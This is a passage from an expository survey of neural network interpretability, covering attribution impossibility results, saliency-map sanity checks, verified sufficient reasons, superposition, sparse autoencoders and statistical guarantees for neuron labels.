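This is a worst-case theorem, and trained networks might never resemble the constructed pairs, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. Suppose f(x) = ax² − x, with a drawn from the standard bell curve, and let the baseline be 0.8 or −0.8 with equal chance. At x = 1 the attribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens about 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the error rate is above a quarter for a family of such cases, but their proof also needs the baseline to average zero, a condition they omit from the proposition. With the baseline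 fixed at 0.9, the signs would differ less than 1% of the time.

Their experiments are better evidence about real networks. They trained ten networks on each of five standard tabular data sets and three image data sets. For 20 test examples per data set, they changed single features by up to 10% of their range and recorded the networks' outputs. They then checked how well attributions predicted the results for recourse and for spurious features. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Three local methods did much better on some of the tabular data sets: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), and LIME (which fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input). On images, every method performed about as well as guessing.

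The baseline mattered here too. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline that set every feature to zero than with one that set every feature to its minimum. Bilodeau and colleagues see no way to know the right baseline in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

### Ranking correlated features

Many users want less than this. They average the size of the attributions over a data set and rank the features by importance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, argue that even such a ranking runs into a contradiction when features are correlated. Three of their premises are properties that one might want from a ranking:

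- **Faithful:** if a model's attribution for feature j is larger than for feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model in the class, for example for every random seed used in training.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom above.

The fourth premise, the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in the same correlated group, the first has a larger attribution than the second in some model, and the second has a larger attribution than the first in another.

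A complete ranking must put one of the two features on top, say j. A stable ranking must then put j on top for all models, including the one that gives k the larger attribution, which contradicts faithfulness. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, the models 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂ make identical predictions. But at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the attributions to x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 1 for the first model, and 1 and 2 for the second.

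The conclusion depends mostly on the fourth premise. Caraker and colleagues argue that this premise holds whenever two features are interchangeable, because swapping them in one good model gives another good model. But real features are rarely exactly interchangeable, and the argument that training will produce both orders includes a step they describe in the preprint as informal. "Faithful" here means only that the ranking agrees with the attributions, which may not match what the network computes.

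Still, rankings often change in practice. The preprint reports a survey of 77 public data sets, with 20 models trained on each using XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees. In 52 of the data sets (68%), the less common order of at least one correlated pair of features appeared in more than 10% of the models. In a separate test with 20 small neural networks, 87% of 435 feature pairs were unstable by the same threshold. Sampling noise in SHAP could account for only 11%. These figures need independent confirmation, because the preprint contains errors. It gives two different values, 60% and 32%, for the survey's power to detect borderline cases. It also misdescribes Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that no method can satisfy both completeness and linearity, although SHAP does.

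The preprint comes with a formal proof for the proof checker Lean, containing 305 theorems and lemmas in 54 files. For the central theorem, Lean confirms that the four premises contradict one another, with no further axioms. It does not confirm that any trained model has the Rashomon property, which the theorem takes as a hypothesis.

Other results in the same files rest on up to 16 axioms, some of them about how tree-based models behave. One axiom makes a feature's attribution proportional to the number of times the trees split on it, and others give formulas for that number. For two features with correlation 0.9, the formulas imply that the dominant one gets 5.26 times as many splits as the other. In the preprint's measurements, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. Lean can verify that the formulas imply 5.26, but not that they describe real trees. The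 formal work did help by exposing two contradictions in an earlier version of the axioms.

Caraker and colleagues recommend not requiring a complete ranking. They average attributions over many trained models and report a tie where the order is unreliable. Averaging the two linear models above would give both inputs 1.5. They report that with 25 or more models, the order of a pair flips less than 1% of the time. But the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, and the bank that rejected the applicant used only one of those models.

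### Saliency maps that ignore the network

A more basic requirement is that an explanation of a network should depend on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. The network soon becomes useless, so a saliency map that explains what it learned should change.

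Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on several networks, including Inception v3, a large image classifier. The maps from the plain gradient changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the ReLU neurons, which produces crisper pictures. Its maps hardly changed, and neither did those of Guided GradCAM, which combines the two methods. They also compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network, and found the two strikingly similar.

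Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the rank correlation between the old and new maps, with signs included, fell to zero almost immediately. Both can happen in a linear network, where the attribution of each pixel is its weight times its value if the baseline is zero. For four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1, the weights 2, −1, 3 and −2 give attributions 0, 0, 3 and −2, and the random weights −1, 4, −2 and 1 give 0, 0, −2 and 1. Both maps highlight the two bright pixels, but the signs are reversed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also stresses this conflict between measurements and visual impressions.

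In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until each had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network classifying it had learned nothing about how digits relate to labels.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images could explain these results. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so if a random network already responds to the digit, a correct map may highlight it both before and after training. The similarity between the two maps then can't be used to judge the method.

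Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map should change. In one, they added a shape to some digit images and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. Guided Backprop now passed the test. Its maps highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and looked different for random ones. They accept that an explanation must depend on the network, but conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also criticizes the version of the test that starts randomizing at the output.

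Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of a new image classifier change a great deal when its weights are randomized, and infers that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result does not establish this, because a method that used the weights only to seed a random pattern would also pass. Passing is therefore only weak evidence for a method, although failing on a suitable task is good evidence against it.

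### Asking the network directly

Attribution still has some legitimate uses despite the impossibility theorem. The theorem applies when a user wants to know how the output would change if a feature changed, but has only the attributions and knows only that the model belongs to a rich class. For a linear model, all the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues tested recover the behaviour exactly. And if a user wants to divide a change in output among the inputs, a complete attribution does so by construction. For AND and OR, giving each input half the change is a sensible division.

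Anyone who can compute attributions can usually also run the network, so they can often answer the other questions more simply by changing an input and looking at the output. Switching off one input distinguishes AND from OR in a single step. The bank can change the applicant's income and run the network again. Attribution can give the same result if the baseline suits the question. With baseline (0, 1), for example, the first input's share is 1 for AND and 0 for OR. But computing that share means comparing the outputs at (1, 1) and (0, 1), which is the same as switching off the first input directly.

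Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then querying the network as often as the task requires. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether raising one pixel by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01 or has no effect at all, and knows that the output never changes by more than the pixel does. If the output changed by 0.01 at some point in the range, it would also change at least slightly at every point less than 0.01 away. Three queries, at increases of 0.008, 0.025 and 0.042, are therefore enough to distinguish the two cases, because every point in the range is less than 0.01 from one of them.

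The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features can change together. The same grid for ten pixels needs 3¹⁰, or 59,049, queries. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that the auditor could detect the effect more than 90% of the time with roughly 20,000 queries chosen at random. Both figures depend on knowing a limit on how fast the output can change. Without one, the output could have a narrow spike between any two queries, and no finite number of queries would rule that out.

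## Sufficient reasons: which inputs fix the answer

A network's weights determine its output on every input, including those nobody has queried, so a program that analyzes the weights can prove a claim about all the inputs in a region. One such claim is that a few input features are enough to fix the answer. The loan applicant, for example, might learn that her income and debts guaranteed a rejection, whatever she wrote on the rest of the form.

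Let f be a network that chooses between answers, such as "accept" and "reject", and let x be one input. A set S of input features is a sufficient reason for the answer f(x) if

f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every allowed input z.

The set of all features is trivially sufficient, so the interesting reasons are the minimal ones, which stop being sufficient if any feature is removed. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) calls these abductive explanations and notes that some researchers call them prime implicant explanations. Their counterpart is a contrastive reason, a set of features whose values can be changed to alter the answer while all the other features stay fixed. It is minimal if changing only some of its features can never alter the answer.

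Take the function x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) at the input (1, 1, 1), where the answer is 1:

| Held at 1 | Free | Can the answer become 0? |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | x₃ | No |
| x₁, x₃ | x₂ | No |
| x₂, x₃ | x₁ | Yes, if x₁ = 0 |
| x₁ | x₂, x₃ | Yes, if x₂ = x₃ = 0 |

The minimal sufficient reasons are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, and the minimal contrastive reasons are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}. With baseline (0, 0, 0), the Shapley values are ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙, which rank x₁ first but don't show that either x₂ or x₃ is enough alongside x₁. Sufficient reasons also distinguish AND from OR, which got equal attributions in the previous section. At (1, 1), a sufficient reason for AND must include both switches, while either switch alone is sufficient for OR.

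### Why each family determines the other

In this example, {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃} each share a feature with both {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}, and no smaller set does. In general, the minimal sufficient reasons are the minimal sets that share a feature with every minimal contrastive reason, and vice versa.

A set of features S is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every minimal contrastive reason. If S shares no feature with some contrastive reason C, then all of C can change while S stays fixed. Some change to C alters the answer, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some change to the features outside S alters the answer. Those features must then contain a minimal contrastive reason, which shares no feature with S.

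For the other direction, changing the features in C can alter the answer exactly when the features outside C are not sufficient. This means that every minimal sufficient reason includes at least one feature in C.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces this duality to earlier work by Reiter, and adds that a feature appears in some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some minimal contrastive one. There can still be far more reasons of one kind than the other. For example, suppose a function of 20 pairs of switches is 1 exactly when every pair has at least one switch on. When all the switches are on, there are only 20 minimal contrastive reasons, one for each pair, but 2²⁰ (more than a million) minimal sufficient reasons, because each is made by picking one switch from every pair.

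Seeing only one sufficient reason for a decision can mislead. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) discusses the classifier (X AND Z) OR (Y AND NOT Z). When all three features are 1, both {X, Z} and {X, Y} are minimal sufficient reasons, but some algorithms can miss {X, Y}. Suppose Z records an applicant's sex. The decision does not depend on it, because X and Y fix the answer for either value of Z, but somebody who saw only {X, Z} might think that it did.

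### How a verifier checks a reason

Researchers can try every combination of three switches. Incomes and pixels vary continuously, so for those they use a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a region. In that region, each free feature usually stays within a distance ε of its current value.

Consider a network with three ReLU neurons that answers "yes" when its score is positive:

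score = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₃) + ReLU(x₂ − x₃) − 1.5

For inputs that aren't negative, this equals x₁ + max(x₂, x₃) − 1.5, so on switches the network computes x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃). At (1, 1, 1) the score is 0.5. Let ε be 1, so that free features range from 0 to 2, and ask whether {x₁, x₂} is a sufficient reason. A verifier can proceed as follows:

1. **Encode the question.** The region is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and 0 ≤ x₃ ≤ 2. The network contributes its weighted sums and its ReLUs. The task is to find a point in the region with a score of 0 or less, or to prove that none exists.
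2. **Search for a counterexample.** At x₃ = 0 the score is 0.5, and at x₃ = 2 it is 1.5. Neither point is a counterexample.
3. **Compute bounds.** Since 1 − x₃ lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(1 − x₃) lies between 0 and 1. Adding the lowest value of each term gives 1 + 0 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5. This is inconclusive, because x₃ and ReLU(1 − x₃) are never both 0.
4. **Split into cases.** If x₃ ≤ 1, the last ReLU passes on 1 − x₃, and the score is 1 + x₃ + (1 − x₃) − 1.5 = 0.5. If x₃ > 1, that ReLU gives 0, and the score is x₃ − 0.5, which is more than 0.5. Both cases are positive, so {x₁, x₂} is sufficient.

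Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. ReLU(u) is never less than u, so x₃ + ReLU(1 − x₃) is at least 1, and the score is at least 0.5 throughout the region. The verifier used in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) relies on bounds of this kind. When a ReLU's input could have either sign, the verifier encloses the ReLU's graph in a triangle, which turns the problem into a much easier one. If the resulting lower bound is positive, the proof is finished. Otherwise the verifier picks one of these ReLUs, splits on the sign of its input, and repeats the search and the bounds in each half.

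Each split can double the number of cases, so 50 undecided ReLUs could produce 2⁵⁰ cases. In practice the verifier runs under a time limit and returns a proof, a counterexample or no decision.

### Freeing one feature at a time

A verifier only checks reasons that are proposed to it. The standard method for finding one starts with all features fixed and tries to free each in turn. At (1, 1, 1), freeing x₁ fails because x₁ = 0 gives a score of −0.5, so x₁ stays fixed. Freeing x₂ succeeds. Freeing x₃ as well fails because the answer changes at x₂ = x₃ = 0, so the result is {x₁, x₃}. Trying x₃ before x₂ would give {x₁, x₂} instead.

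The result is minimal because the set of free features only grows. A counterexample that stops the method from freeing x₁ early on is still a counterexample when more features are free. The method therefore needs only one query per feature, provided that the verifier can always decide the query.

However, a minimal reason is not necessarily the smallest. For (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃ at (1, 1, 1), freeing x₃ first leads to {x₁, x₂}, although {x₃} is also sufficient. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), finding a smallest reason is computationally hard even for decision trees and harder still for neural networks.

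### Larger networks and undecided pixels

De Palma and colleagues speed up the method in their program FaVeX. It tries to free many features together and halves the group when the proof fails. Once the proof fails for a single feature, it switches to freeing features one by one. It also reuses earlier case splits and searches for counterexamples by starting from the previous near miss and changing only the newly freed features. On a network with 20 ReLUs that classifies handwritten digits, these changes cut the average time per image from 183 seconds to 21.

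These are its average results for digit images, which have 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. The ReLU counts for the two largest networks refer to colour images of similar size.

| ReLUs | ε | Images tested | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 100 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 100 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| About 25,000 | 0.25 | 10 | 255 | 10 minutes |
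| About 230,000 | 0.25 | 3 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, since a larger ε is more demanding. Still, the explanation for the largest network covers 58% of the image, which is too much for a person to find useful as a reason. The two large networks also had special training that makes them easier to verify.

Many of those pixels may not belong in the explanation. When the standard method reaches its time limit before deciding whether a pixel is needed, it keeps that pixel fixed. On the largest network, it took about four hours per image and kept 452 pixels without finding a counterexample for any of them. The set is still a sufficient reason, but nobody knows whether it is close to minimal.

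De Palma and colleagues therefore changed the procedure to put undecided pixels in a separate group and let them vary in later queries. This makes counterexamples easier to find. On the largest network, the program found them for 207 pixels and left 249 undecided. But a counterexample may now depend on changes to undecided pixels. In their small example with nine features, the standard method proves that feature 8 can be free while feature 7 stays fixed. The new method leaves feature 7 undecided, lets it vary, and then finds a counterexample when it frees feature 8. This counterexample does not show that feature 8 is necessary.

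### Regions instead of fixed values

A sufficient reason such as {x₁, x₂} means that the answer is "yes" when both features are exactly 1. For the three-neuron network, the answer is also "yes" whenever x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, because max(x₂, x₃) is at least x₂. This more general condition covers (0.7, 0.9, 0), for example, and shows that a higher x₁ can make up for a lower x₂.

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) computes such formulas automatically. Its method gives a logic solver two contradictory statements, that the input has its present values and that the network gives a different answer. The solver extracts from the proof of this contradiction a formula that follows from the first statement and still contradicts the second. This formula, called a Craig interpolant, describes a region in which the answer cannot change. The method calls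 the solver once instead of once for each feature.

For a network with 13 inputs and 50 hidden neurons that predicts the risk of a heart attack, most versions of the method took 0.04 seconds and produced an average of 51 equations and inequalities. Removing redundant ones reduced this to about four in the best case, but took 17 seconds. For a digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons, the formulas took about ten seconds and had 209 terms in three of the five versions tested. Another version averaged 67,331 terms. Labbaf and colleagues acknowledge that unsimplified formulas can be too complicated to read, and almost all their attempts to simplify those for the digit classifier ran out of time.

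### Networks designed to have short reasons

Another option is to choose a network whose structure makes the smallest reason easy to find. A neural additive model applies a separate small network to each feature and adds the results:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

We take the answer to be "yes" when the score is at least 0. For each feature, we find the largest drop in fᵢ that any allowed change to xᵢ can cause. A set of features can vary freely without changing a "yes" answer if their largest drops add up to no more than the current score.

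Suppose the score is 4.8 and the drops for four features are 1, 1.5, 2 and 4. The first three drops add up to 4.5, so those features can all be free, and the fourth feature is a sufficient reason by itself. Freeing the fourth feature first would leave 0.8, which is less than any other drop, so the reason would contain the other three features. Freeing the features with the smallest drops first always gives a smallest reason.

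*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier to narrow down each drop until the features can be ordered. A binary search then finds how many can be left free. On breast cancer data, the reasons averaged 4.0 features and took 36 seconds to find, against 16.6 features and 635 seconds for the standard method with a fixed feature order. On HELOC, a data set of credit applications, the reasons were also shorter (5.6 features instead of 15.6) but took longer to find (318 seconds instead of 146).

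Additive models are often considered easy to interpret because one can plot each fᵢ. Bassan and colleagues tested this by replacing each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took about seven seconds on HELOC, but only 25% of the resulting reasons were sufficient, and only 31% were on another credit data set. The samples missed low points of the functions, so the method let features vary that could change the answer.

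Purely additive models can't represent interactions, such as a debt that matters only at low incomes. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) allow parts that depend on several features, and prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason can then be as hard as for general networks. This is because parts can share a feature. Suppose x₁ and x₃ are fixed and two parts both depend on x₂. One part is −2 at x₂ = 0 and 3 at x₂ = 1, and the other is 3 at x₂ = 0 and −2 at x₂ = 1. Their sum is always 1, so {x₁, x₃} is sufficient for "yes". But adding each part's lowest value gives −4, which can't occur because the two parts reach their lowest values at different values of x₂.

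One solution is to accept this pessimistic sum. The reasons are still sufficient but may be longer than necessary, and on average they were shorter than those of both standard methods on only four of nine data sets. The other solution is to let features interact only within small separate groups, so that the calculation can treat each group as a single feature. This gave the shortest reasons on all nine data sets. On German credit data, they contained 31% of the features, against 55% for the better of the two standard methods. The accuracy of these models was within two percentage points of that of models with all pairwise interactions on every data set. With larger groups, however, the method had much more difficulty finishing.

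### Likely inputs only

The guarantee for a sufficient reason covers every allowed input, including inputs that would never occur. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree that distinguishes images of 0 from images of 1. Fixing some set of pixels may guarantee the answer "0" on every real image of either digit. But if the other pixels can take any values, they may form part of a cat, and the tree may answer "1". The set is then not a sufficient reason unless more pixels are added.

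Limiting changes to a small ε excludes the cat, but it also excludes most other images of 0 and 1. Amir and colleagues instead add a detector π that gives 1 for likely inputs and 0 for the rest, and weaken the requirement:

if π(x on S, z elsewhere) = 1, then f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x).

Considering only likely inputs can shorten a reason. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in all likely inputs, then {x₂} alone is a sufficient reason for x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) at (1, 1, 1), because x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1.

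However, the detector may be much more complex than the network it helps to explain. Recognising every plausible image of a 0 or a 1 is harder than telling the two apart, and may require a large neural network. Finding a minimal reason for a decision tree takes polynomial time over all inputs, but Amir and colleagues show that it becomes NP-hard with such a detector. The guarantee is also only as reliable as the detector, and it does not cover unlikely inputs that an attacker chooses deliberately, such as a road sign with stickers.

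Restricting the domain also brings back the problem with conditional SHAP. If two features are always equal in likely inputs, either one can be a sufficient reason, even if the network ignores it. Such a reason is enough to predict the answer but doesn't identify which feature the network uses, so whether it is acceptable depends on what the user wants to know.

### Different computations with the same reasons

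Sufficient reasons depend only on the function that a network computes, so even with an exact verifier and the right domain, they don't show how the network computes it. The three-neuron network computes the larger of x₂ and x₃ as x₃ + ReLU(x₂ − x₃), and another network could compute it as x₂ + ReLU(x₃ − x₂). The two networks have the same sufficient and contrastive reasons at every input, but at (1, 1, 0) the neuron that compares x₂ with x₃ has activation 1 in the first network and 0 in the second.

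## Internal features: what the activations represent

The two networks at the end of the previous section give the same answers but have different activations. To describe the difference, we need to know what the activations represent. In a network with three neurons, we can tell from the weights that one neuron compares x₂ with x₃. In larger networks, many neurons respond to inputs that seem to have nothing in common. One neuron in a small language model fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and many researchers have stopped looking for meanings in single neurons.

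### Features as directions

Suppose a layer has m neurons, and let h(x) be the list of their activations on input x. The linear assumption is that

h(x) ≈ f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_k(x)·d_k

Each dᵢ is a fixed list of m numbers, or a direction in m-dimensional space, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of some property in the input. An internal feature is a property with its own direction. The assumption might not hold for a given network, because a property could have different directions in different contexts, or its effect on the activations could depend on what else is present.

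A neuron also corresponds to a direction, the one along its own coordinate axis. Features can lie along other directions. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent two features with d₁ = (1, 1) and d₂ = (1, −1). An input with feature strengths 3 and 1 then gives activations 3d₁ + d₂ = (4, 2). Neither activation alone determines either strength, but a later layer can recover both exactly with weighted sums, since half the sum of the activations is 3 and half their difference is 1.

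A feature isn't the same as a human concept either. People may have no word for the property that a direction represents, and a concept that people find simple may not correspond to a single direction. In a talk at PRISM, a reading club at Harvard, Sheridan Feucht discussed how the language model Llama-3.1-8B represents the months. They lie on a circle, which takes at least two directions. The model works out the month three months after November by computing 3 + 11 = 14 with a general addition mechanism and then converting 14 to February. The shape of a representation can therefore suggest the wrong computation, in this case moving around the circle.

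### How one number can store two features

If a layer has at least as many neurons as features, the features' directions can all be perpendicular, and weighted sums of the activations recover the strength of every feature. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so some directions must overlap. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) say there is ample evidence of superposition in neural networks.

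The standard toy model of superposition compresses n inputs into fewer numbers and then tries to restore them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one input. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives the dot product of h with each column, and the bias b and the ReLU then reduce interference from the other inputs.

In the smallest case there are two inputs and one number to store them in. With W = (1, −1) and b = 0, the stored number is h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Suppose each input is zero most of the time and active, meaning positive, 5% of the time, independently of the other:

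| x₁ | x₂ | h | Outputs | How often this case occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 90.25% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0 | 4.75% |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0, 0.6 | 4.75% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2, 0 | 0.25% |

The network recovers both features unless both are active, which happens in 0.25% of cases. The ReLU is essential because without it, the second row would give 0.8 and −0.8.

The alternative is to store only x₁ and always guess the average value for x₂. If active inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each is active with probability p, the average squared errors are

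sharing: p²/3, storing only x₁: p/3 − p²/4

When each feature is active with probability p = 0.05, sharing one dimension between two features gives an error of about 0.0008, compared with 0.016 for storing only one of them. Storing only one is better once p exceeds 4/7. Superposition therefore gives a lower error when features are rarely active.

The bias becomes useful with more features. Five directions can be spaced evenly around a plane, 72 degrees apart. If one feature has strength 1, the readings for its two neighbours are 0.31 instead of 0. A bias of −0.31 removes these false readings but lowers the correct one to 0.69. Interference is much weaker in high dimensions, since two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 1%.

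The toy model shows that superposition can reduce the loss, but not that large networks use it. Polysemantic neurons don't show this either, because they could arise without superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways this could happen. The earlier layer with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) is an example of one. Both of its neurons respond to both features, even though there are only two features for two neurons.

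### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

If a network does use superposition, somebody has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rewrite each h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

z = ReLU(Eh + e), ĥ = Dz + c

The columns of D, which have length 1, are the dictionary, and each entry of z is the strength of one direction. In its basic form, training minimises the average of

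‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(z₁ + … + z_k)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength, which pushes most entries of z to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

For the toy network's h = x₁ − x₂, a good dictionary has the directions 1 and −1. The penalty distorts the strengths slightly. When h = 0.8 and λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at z₁ = 0.7 instead of 0.8. Cancellation between the features is a more serious problem. When x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.6, h is 0.2, so even with a tiny λ the autoencoder detects one weak feature instead of two strong ones. It reconstructs h almost perfectly but can't recover x₁ and x₂, because h contains only their difference.

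The wrong dictionary can have a lower loss than the true one, even when the activations contain all the information. Suppose a network has perpendicular unit directions a for "animal" and d for "dog". Since every dog is an animal, the activations are a + d for dogs and a for other animals. The true dictionary {a, d} describes a dog with strengths 1 and 1, a total of 2. A dictionary with a and the unit direction halfway between a and d describes a dog with a single strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries can reconstruct every activation, and the total for other animals is 1 in each, so the second has the lower loss even though its "animal" feature is inactive for every dog.

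Researchers call this absorption. A related effect is splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. William Dorrell of Harvard's Kempner Institute argued in another talk at PRISM, in May 2026, that both effects follow from how the penalty and the ban on negative strengths interact with the data. His analysis doesn't assume that there are true features to find. He also found that in some cases features eventually stop splitting, even as the dictionary keeps growing.

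### Whether the dictionaries are right, and whether they agree

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers test sparse autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in such data but recovered only 9% of the true features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

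They also trained autoencoders on real language models and compared them with versions in which either the dictionary's directions or its activation patterns were fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, while the fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. Other researchers have trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Some features of trained models clearly reflect what the model learned, but the usual summary scores often can't show whether a dictionary has found any of them. Some saliency maps had a similar weakness, as they hardly changed when the network's weights were random.

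In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. With a dictionary of about 131,000 directions on one layer of Llama 3 8B, two runs shared only 30% of their features. Autoencoders with the penalty above agreed more often than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths. If a network had one true list of features and the method found it, the runs would agree. But agreement alone would not show that the list was correct, because every run could make the same mistake.

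The dictionaries can still be useful for exploring a model, but *Methodological disaster zone* points out that they do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of methods for detecting and steering concepts in language models. Labels are another source of error. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature that researchers labelled "God" might also activate on any awe-inspiring text, or on text unrelated to religion.

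### A guarantee for labels

Of the steps described here, only labelling has a theorem with an explicit error. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) treats labelling as machine learning in reverse, since it involves looking for a concept that matches a neuron rather than a network that matches a human concept. The same analysis applies to a dictionary direction.

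Labelling a neuron starts with a finite list C of candidate concepts and n probing inputs drawn at random. Each concept is a function that indicates whether an input has a given property, such as "contains a cat". A similarity score measures how well each concept matches the neuron, and the highest-scoring concept becomes the label. A poor concept may score well on these inputs by luck.

One simple score is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the concept is present exactly when the neuron is on. For a single concept, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured accuracy is far from the true one. Adding up these chances over the whole list shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every measured accuracy is within

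r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) )

of its true value. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. The chosen label may be overrated by that much and the best one underrated by as much, so the label is at most 4.6 points worse than the best in the list.

This guarantee holds over a distribution, and it is only as informative as the score. In one of the simulations by Yan and colleagues, the neuron is on for 5% of inputs, the concept is present in 0.1%, and both occur together in 0.09%. The accuracy is 95.08%, but a concept that never occurred would have an accuracy of 95%, and this concept is present in only 1.8% of the inputs that turn the neuron on. We therefore learn almost nothing about this neuron by measuring accuracy precisely, even though accuracy converged fastest of the five scores in their simulations.

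Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences for which the neuron is on. It would be more informative, but only images that contain the concept count towards it. About ten of 10,000 images would contain it, so the margin of error would grow from 2.3 to 73 points. Reducing it to 2.3 points again would take about ten million images.

Yan and colleagues also test whether a label would change with different probing inputs. They resample the images 100 times, label the neuron each time, and collect the most frequent labels until these cover 95 of the 100 runs. Their second theorem gives a minimum probability that this set contains the right concept, provided that the concept is in the list and beats every other concept there by a fixed margin. The proof treats the runs as independent, but they all reuse the same images, so an unrepresentative collection could skew all of them together. The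 paper also prints the formula in two contradictory versions. If each run has a 1% chance of being wrong and the set covers 95 runs, one version gives a minimum probability of 99.7% and the other practically zero.

A label can score high even when the neuron responds to something else. Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to represent lung opacity but responds to hospital markings. If the two nearly always occur together in the probing images, "lung opacity" will get a high score, and the theorem will correctly guarantee that score for that distribution, but not for images from a hospital with different markings.

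The label also describes only when the neuron fires, not how it affects the rest of the network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John". It does so when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention John.

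### The case for going back to neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped establish the idea of superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too soon. He thinks the best-known evidence for superposition was misread and that most neurons have one coherent job, but he calls his argument a working hypothesis.

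The most famous polysemantic neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape they share. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the noses of bullet trains and the corners of pool tables also activate it, while round shapes inhibit it. These extra cases matter because one can always invent a description that covers two known examples, and a description is more credible if it also predicts new ones. Head Topics adds that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape in common.

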